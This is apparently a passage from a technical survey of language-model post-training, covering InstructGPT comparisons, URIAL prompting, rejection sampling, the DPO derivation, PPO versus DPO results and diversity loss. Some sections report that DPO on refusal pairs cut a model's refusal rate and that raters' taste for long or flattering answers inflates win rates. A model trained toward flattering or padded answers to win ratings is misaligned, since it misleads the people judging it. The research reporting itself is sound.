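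People can prefer a small trained model even if it has not become more capable. On Bai and colleagues' standard language tests, the smaller models did worse after training on human feedback. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about as well when it did. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could therefore give the wrong idea of how much this training reduces models' capability.

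In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35 per cent of the time and GPT-3's 19 per cent of the time. This supports the finding that people prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3. A model fine-tuned on summaries that had been improved using 100 pieces of written feedback reached 51 per cent, level with the human writers.

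*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) further trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, on preferences between summaries. In human evaluation, the resulting model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. The larger model had already been through Meta's post-training, so the result shows the value of extra training for one task but doesn't compare the small model with a base model.

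### Was the contest fair to GPT-3?

The main test used prompts that customers had written for early InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which generally weren't phrased as instructions. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The choice of prompts may have affected the margin, but it doesn't explain why InstructGPT won.

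It is harder to dismiss the objection that the annotators were not the users and had to guess what a customer wanted. Bringing in new annotators doesn't solve this, because they were guessing too.

In the dialogue experiments by Bai and colleagues, crowd workers also preferred the trained models. These experiments come closer to real use because the workers judged responses to their own requests. But the workers were paid to think of things to ask and moved on to the next task without relying on the answers, so they would not discover later that an answer was wrong. Raters also tend to favour long or flattering answers, which can inflate a trained model's win rate.

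Another objection is that GPT-3 was a weak example of a large model. Brown and colleagues trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is about 230 tokens per parameter for the 1.3-billion-parameter model but fewer than two for the largest. Later developers used far more text per parameter for their large models, so a modern base model with 175 billion parameters would be harder to beat. The claim about a hundredfold difference in size therefore depends partly on how OpenAI trained its models in 2020. The objection applies less to the 85 per cent win rate, because both models in that comparison started from the same pretraining.

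### Base models with better prompts

Two hours of work on a prompt had closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so a better prompt might close more of it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this with newer base models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first looked at how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters answer 1,000 requests, and at each token they checked what its base model would have predicted from the same preceding text.

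The chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token 77.7 per cent of the time, and among its three most likely 92.2 per cent of the time. The two models differed most on words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and on words used for refusals. They also differed most near the start of an answer. Once an answer had begun in the right style, the base model would mostly have continued it the same way.

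This suggests that a prompt might be enough to start the base model off in the right style. The researchers' method, URIAL, places a general description of a good assistant and three sample questions with answers before the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. They then had GPT-4 rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rate their safety. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

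| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, plain template | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B base, plain template | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.67 |

The small chat model easily beat a base model ten times its size when the base model's prompt had only a template marking the question and answer. With three examples in its prompt, the large base model beat the small chat model and slightly outscored the chat version of the same large model. Lin and colleagues report that human comparisons supported their conclusions. In a separate check, human preferences matched the GPT-based judgements 87.8 per cent of the time.

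URIAL's prompt, however, borrows some of the results of preference optimisation. The researchers wrote its sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a summary, because people preferred that style to plain answers. They suspect that ChatGPT uses lists so often because it was trained on human feedback. They also say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

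*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The trained model had the higher average in all nine pairs. The gap was only 0.09 points for Llama 2 70B but 2.49 points for GPT-4, whose base version scored 6.50 with URIAL and whose released version scored 8.99.

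Much of the gap between base and trained GPT-4 came from the second turn, where the base model scored 5.04 and the trained model 9.03. URIAL's examples contain only one question and answer each, so they don't show the model how to handle a follow-up. Adding two-turn examples raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the trained version's 7.73. Increasing the number of examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

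The method of picking tokens also affected the scores. When the program always chose the most probable token and discouraged repetition, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. At more random settings the base model did much worse, while its trained version did about as well as before. Some of a base model's apparent inability to follow instructions may therefore come from sampling, and training has the benefit of making the model less sensitive to these settings.

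The first-turn scores of Zhao and colleagues also allow a rough comparison between the value of training and the value of size:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model (7 or 8 billion), URIAL | 5.75 | 6.84 |
| Large base model (70 billion), URIAL | 7.61 | 7.71 |
| Small model after Meta's post-training | 7.14 | 8.29 |

Post-training raised the small model's score by about 1.4 points in both families. The large base model scored 1.9 points above the small base model in Llama 2 but only 0.9 above it in Llama 3, so the small trained model scored lower than the large base model in Llama 2 and higher in Llama 3. The gap between the base models narrowed mainly because the small one improved by more than a point between the two generations, while the large one hardly changed. Better pretraining therefore does not automatically favour the larger model, though the objection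 about GPT-3 might suggest that it does.

The benefit of size may appear to shrink partly because the test uses everyday questions, which reveal little of what else a strong model can do. Another limitation is that GPT-4 judged the answers rather than a person. Still, the Llama 2 result clearly shows that a large base model with a good prompt can beat a small trained one, so the InstructGPT finding is not a general rule about training and size.

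## Learning from rankings without reinforcement learning

PPO takes a lot of compute because the policy has to keep generating new responses while three other models process them. Two simpler methods replace it with something close to ordinary supervised training. Rejection sampling keeps the reward model but fine-tunes the policy on its own highest-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

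### Fine-tuning on the best of several responses

In rejection sampling, the policy generates $K$ responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. The loss is the same as for fine-tuning on human demonstrations, but the training responses come from the policy itself.

The gain grows slowly with $K$. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0, and the best of 100 is 2.5. The method also limits how far the policy can move in one round. It selects a response at most $K$ times as often as the policy generates it, so a model that learned the selections perfectly would make no response more than $K$ times as probable. However, the method discards the other $K-1$ responses, so the policy never learns what was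 wrong with them.

Meta used only rejection sampling for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models; later versions added PPO after rejection sampling. According to *Llama 2*, only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the responses. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected responses, so they learned from a stronger model's output rather than their own.

### Llama 3's six rounds

For Llama 3, Meta combined rejection sampling with DPO and left out PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with the same steps:

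1. Annotators talk to the latest models and compare two responses at each turn, usually from models with different training. They record how strongly they prefer the better one, and sometimes edit it to improve it further.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs that the annotators found similar.
3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
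4. Meta fine-tunes the base model on these responses, together with other model-written data and a small amount of human-written data.
5. DPO trains the resulting model, mainly on the newest comparisons.

The improved models then produce the responses for the next round. Human comparisons affect the model directly through DPO and indirectly through the reward model, which selects the fine-tuning data. Meta uses old comparisons for the reward model but mostly new ones for DPO, because the new responses are closer to what the current policy would write.

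Meta also tried PPO. It found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from PPO's objective of reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, this is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

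where the sum covers every possible response. PPO improves the policy by trial and error. The DPO derivation instead works out what the best policy must look like.

Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The total changes in proportion to the bracket for A minus the bracket for B. (The move also changes the logarithms slightly, but those effects cancel.) If A's bracket is larger, the move helps, and if B's is larger, the opposite move helps. At the best policy $\pi^*$ no move can help, so the bracket must have the same value for every response. That value can depend on the prompt, so call it $c(x)$:

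$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c(x)$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x) = e^{c(x)/\beta}$. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalising term $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Suppose that only two responses are possible, the reference model finds them equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better one becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as probable as the other, which means 88 per cent against 12.

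Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the equation also works in the other direction. Given a policy, it shows which reward that policy is optimal for:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Only the log-ratio of each response is left. For the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, it is

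$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

This formula requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses, so training needs no sampling, reward model or value model. Because the dataset is fixed, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts.

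For example, if the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the policy makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62 per cent, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the probability was 50 per cent and the loss was 0.69.

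The update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, here $0.1 \times (1 - 0.62)$, or about 0.04. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, as it does when training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If they were −1 and −6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47, but the chosen response would be only about 0.37 times as probable as before. Some other response, perhaps one that no annotator has seen, must then have become more probable.

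DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case.

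Their explanation starts from how a model chooses a word. The model compares its internal state with a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in its vocabulary, and gives high scores to words whose vectors point the same way as the state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction removes most of that shared meaning. The remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

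The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, and labelled refusals as better. DPO was supposed to make the model refuse more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The model already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70 per cent of the pairs, and training lowered the probability of refusing in general.

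Longer responses cause trouble when the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected responses are similar. The researchers measured this similarity and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses were least similar. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses also stopped the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. They think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well and a slightly different answer may be just as good.

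Meta took the second approach with Llama 3 and added the fine-tuning loss at a weight of 0.2. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected responses, so DPO would push their probability up and down at once. When Meta left them in, models sometimes stopped abruptly or repeated the end of an answer.

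### Learning from a fixed set of responses

Likelihood displacement is hard to notice because DPO does not sample responses from the policy during training. PPO samples throughout training, so a bad response that becomes common will soon appear and receive a low score, unless the reward model overrates it.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The reference model writes responses 1 and 2 each half the time and never writes response 3. The data consists of one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of response 2 is zero, so a policy that writes response 1 a tenth of the time and response 3 otherwise minimises it. PPO's KL penalty would rule that policy out, because the penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

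This doesn't contradict the derivation, which assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every response. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. The example shows that DPO can produce a bad policy, not that it usually will, since real training starts at the reference model and stops long before any probability reaches zero. But in a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of a response that was missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

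Because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, it also depends on the quality of the responses in it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the result depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones.

### PPO against DPO

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with up to 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54 per cent of the time when the question mentioned conciseness and 47 per cent when it did not, so the choice of judge could reverse the result.

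*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in a more controlled test. Every run started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used one of five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 comparisons from each. DPO trained directly on the comparisons, while PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average.

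PPO's largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), while DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness. The safety figure is misleading because the gap came mostly from one dataset, made of votes by visitors to a public chatbot site, on which DPO scored 67.3 for safety and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of data made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO. When they ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model. The best results came from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons made by another model. Switching from DPO to PPO on that dataset raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2, and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 62.8.

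Xu and colleagues found larger gaps. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They also tested programming with a 34-billion-parameter model, where a program could check the answers. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses between rounds of training. These are the percentages of problems solved:

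| Method | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

After DPO, the model often wrote meaningless code on CodeContests. It had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO could run the tests on each program the model wrote. The methods therefore differed in what they could learn from as well as in their loss. PPO also needed careful tuning to outperform iterative DPO. With a batch size of 64 and without rescaled advantages, it solved only 18.0 per cent of the introductory problems, fewer than iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1 per cent, larger batches to 42.3, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4.

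Another of their experiments suggests that much of DPO's problem comes from the fixed dataset. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put safety before helpfulness, starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instruction data. After DPO, 55.4 per cent of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5 per cent after PPO. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8 per cent, because the policy then started closer to the data. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9 per cent, although PPO's responses remained far more helpful.

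Results can also change with the model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and several of its variants. In a 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning was the most accurate at 18.4 per cent, followed by DPO at 14.4 and SimPO, a variant with no reference model, at 6.9. With 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8 per cent, DPO at 83.9 and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4. The study attributes the reversal to size. However, accuracy with supervised fine-tuning rose by 58 points between the two models, which suggests that they may differ in other ways too. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a loss from tests with small models.

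### Fresh responses for DPO

If the fixed dataset causes most of DPO's problems, DPO should improve when its pairs come from the current policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having another language model compare new responses during training. In its human evaluations on several tasks, this online version beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

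Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of fresh responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied only how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. For general requests, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO paired a correct one with an incorrect one.

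| Training | New parameters for the writer | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to judge answers to everyday requests and adjusts for their length. Offline DPO used responses that the starting model had written, so its disadvantage came from those responses going out of date during training. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO. On a second chat benchmark with a different judge, GRPO scored slightly higher than online DPO, 54.3 to 50.4. For mathematics, updating the response-generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, which lets a developer generate many responses in parallel.

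These experiments used one model, and the reward model favoured long answers, which made responses grow during online training on general requests. The mathematics runs showed little likelihood displacement, as the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much, and adding a fine-tuning loss brought no benefit. It probably helped that one answer in each mathematics pair was right and the other wrong, which made the two more distinct. The use of fresh responses can't fully explain the result, because the refusals that Razin and colleagues used also came from the model itself.

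Online DPO is more complex than DPO because it needs a judge and must generate text during training. It still needs no value model, and it learns from two responses per prompt, whereas GRPO uses a larger group.

The French company Mistral used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. As Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ministral 3*, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt after supervised fine-tuning. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and both responses together, and estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. The DPO loss then counts both possible verdicts in proportion to their probability. In its basic form, with $m$ as the margin in favour of the first response, this gives

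$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4, where the policy's implied preference is also 80 per cent. Ordinary DPO treats every verdict as certain, so widening the margin always lowers its loss, even when the two responses are almost equally good.

Mistral also automatically counts a response as the loser if it gets stuck in an endless loop. This works because the policy is writing the responses, whereas a fixed dataset from other models may contain no such loops for DPO to correct. Liu and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning alone or offline DPO, but give no figures for the comparison.

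Mistral also applied online DPO to its reasoning models, after GRPO had trained them on mathematics, code and general tasks. The reasoning models solved hard problems better but were worse at conversation. The reward model received only the final answers, with the reasoning removed. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the online DPO version because it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

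## What each stage contributes and why the order matters

Supervised fine-tuning comes first because PPO, rejection sampling and online DPO all learn from the model's own responses, so they need a model that already produces some good ones. Preference optimisation then scores whole responses instead of single tokens, and lowers the probability of bad responses as well as raising that of good ones. When the responses come from the current policy, it also corrects mistakes the model makes that someone else's demonstrations may not cover.

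### Why imitation comes first

Suppose a base model writes a usable response 0.1 per cent of the time. A developer samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and gives usable responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Only about 8 of the 1,000 groups of responses will contain a usable one. In the other 992, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from them, and PPO learns very little once its value model predicts zero. If supervised fine-tuning first raises the rate to 30 per cent, about 942 groups will contain both usable and unusable responses.

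The size of the updates illustrates the same point. If the model makes one choice, with probability $p = \sigma(z)$ of a usable response, the average reward is $p$, which rises with the score $z$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. Imitating a usable demonstration instead raises $\log p$, which grows with $z$ at a rate of $1-p$.

| Chance of a usable response | Push from the reward | Push from a demonstration |
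|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At the start of training, a demonstration changes the model about a thousand times as much as the reward does. By the time the model is right 90 per cent of the time, their effects are nearly equal.

A reward model reduces the problem because its graded scores will still differ across eight bad responses, but those differences mostly reflect which response is least bad. The comparisons would also be less informative. If annotators compared two responses to each prompt, only 0.2 per cent of the base model's pairs would include a usable response, against 51 per cent of the fine-tuned model's.

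In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Every run that started from the base model, without fine-tuning first, failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract an answer. A stronger base model may not need fine-tuning first, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve reasoning problems without it. When Chu and colleagues started from a model that had been fine-tuned too much, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under changed rules.

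Imitation can itself be written as a kind of reinforcement learning, which makes the difference between the stages more exact. In their survey, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set out the identity. For a demonstration $y^*$, it amounts to

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

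The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero unless the response copies the demonstration exactly, and for an exact copy, it is larger the less likely the model was to produce it. This is why imitation works even when the model almost never produces a good answer. But an equally good answer in different words gets no reward, whereas a reward model could score it just as highly.

### Measuring the stages separately

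In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) measured what each stage adds to the base model LLaMA 7B. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions, collected human comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses to another 10,000, and ran PPO with 20,000 more. Crowd workers then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Training | Preferred to Davinci003 |
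|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 37.9% |
| SFT, then fine-tuning on the highest-scored samples | 45.7% |
| SFT, with a reward model picking the best of 1,024 samples | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 38 of the 49 points gained between the base model and the PPO model. Fine-tuning on five times as much data did not improve the result further. Because the demonstrations came from Davinci003, one would expect imitation to level off near a 50 per cent win rate against that model, but PPO exceeded 50 per cent.

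Training on the preferred responses as extra demonstrations did not help either. The small model had generated these responses, which were chosen from pairs, so this training replaced a stronger model's answers with weaker ones. PPO used the same comparisons but also learned from the rejected responses, through the reward model.

Some of PPO's 11-point gain probably reflects length. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, picking the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and PPO's answers were longer still. The crowd workers liked long answers. They preferred the PPO model to Davinci003 slightly more often than they preferred ChatGPT to Davinci003, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. On a similar automatic test without that instruction, ChatGPT won 89 per cent of the time and the PPO model won 44 per cent.

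*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each stage of a newer recipe: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

| Test | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 70B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
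| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
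| Average of all 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO helped most on AlpacaEval, the test that comes closest to measuring which answer people would prefer. It accounts for over 40 per cent of DPO's improvement to the smaller model's average score and about half of its improvement to the larger model's. The mathematics scores also rose a lot, so DPO changed more than style. Factual recall did not improve. Safety fell by more than five points, which shows that later training can weaken what an earlier stage taught.

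RLVR added little to the average of either model. It did more for the 405-billion-parameter version, raising the MATH score to 67.3 after DPO had lowered it from 63.4 to 59.9. These figures show what each stage added in this order and with its own data, not what it would achieve alone. The team also used these tests to choose its data and settings, so the figures may somewhat overstate the gains.

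### Performance on unfamiliar requests

Users ask for things no training set covers, so a stage might be worth having mainly because its effects carry over to new inputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether they do, using the AlpacaFarm models and LLaMA 7B models they trained to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO models beat the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

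A better model should win on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it is more useful to compare how far each model's win rate drops on unfamiliar ones. When the summarisers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, the win rates of the SFT and PPO models dropped by about the same amount. The drops were also similar on a mixed set of instructions from other sources. PPO's win rate dropped much less than SFT's only on the hardest set, where each request contained several steps that often built on one another. This is decent evidence that preference training helps with large changes in input, but it comes from only one set of instructions.

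The reward model for summaries lost little accuracy when it was applied to news instead of Reddit posts. It was 75.8 per cent accurate on Reddit comparisons and 71.6 per cent accurate on news comparisons, and people also agree less about news summaries.

Chu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Starting from one fine-tuned model, they continued with either more demonstrations or PPO, using equal computation, and then changed the rules. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained on compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". These are the results for the text versions under the new rules:

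| Task | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The model was probably still giving compass directions, since it scored only 1.3 per cent. All its demonstrations had used them, so it had no examples showing that the format could change. The failure came from narrow demonstrations as much as from imitation. FLAN also learned by imitation, but from dozens of varied datasets, and it followed instructions for kinds of task it had never seen.

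Later work tries to reduce the gap by improving imitation. Jiang and colleagues describe DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability. This offsets the division by probability in the formula above, so unlikely demonstrations get less weight. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples to try to close the gap in models that handle images. It also notes that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. The slogan is therefore too broad. Chu and colleagues' rewards also came from a program that checked answers, not from human preferences.

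### Less varied answers

In summarisation, the gains came with less varied output. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though about as varied in their logical claims. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. The researchers found no meaningful differences for instruction following, but their measures are less suited to the longer answers in that task.

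The objective favours this narrowing because the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If two equally likely summaries have rewards that differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer the one with the higher reward only 55 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the best policy produces that summary rather than the other 98 per cent of the time.

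When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, variety fell further and so did quality. The formula for the optimum implies that variety should have recovered, so it does not fully describe what PPO does in practice.

Preference training is not always the main cause, either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage on 15 tasks. The Think version learned by imitating 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and imitated answers from a wider range of sources. The table shows how the variety in meaning among 16 answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's:

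| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety. Which stage removes variety therefore depends heavily on the data, and imitating only two teachers can remove most of it before preference training begins. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that it also depends on how variety is measured, since imitation and reward training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of finished texts differently.

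Losing variety is partly a good thing, because some of it comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, only 38 per cent of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on tasks with precise instructions. In story writing, both finished models beat the base model in over 97 per cent of comparisons, but 16 of their stories contained about as much variety as 2.6 completely different ones, down from 6.9 for the base model.

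### Why a reward model helps

One explanation for the gains is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, which is a weaker version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model solved 56 per cent of problems at the first attempt and the finished Think model 93 per cent. Given 16 attempts, every model solved between 94 and 97 per cent, so the base model could find the answers, but not reliably. A result from *AlpacaFarm* also fits this explanation, since picking the best of 1,024 samples from the SFT model recovered over half of PPO's gain without changing the model.

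However, GSM8K is easy for current models, and success in one of 16 attempts is little evidence about problems that a base model never solves. The explanation also leaves a puzzle. If good answers are already among the samples, something has to pick them out. The reward model learns to do this from the same comparisons that DPO uses directly, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do.

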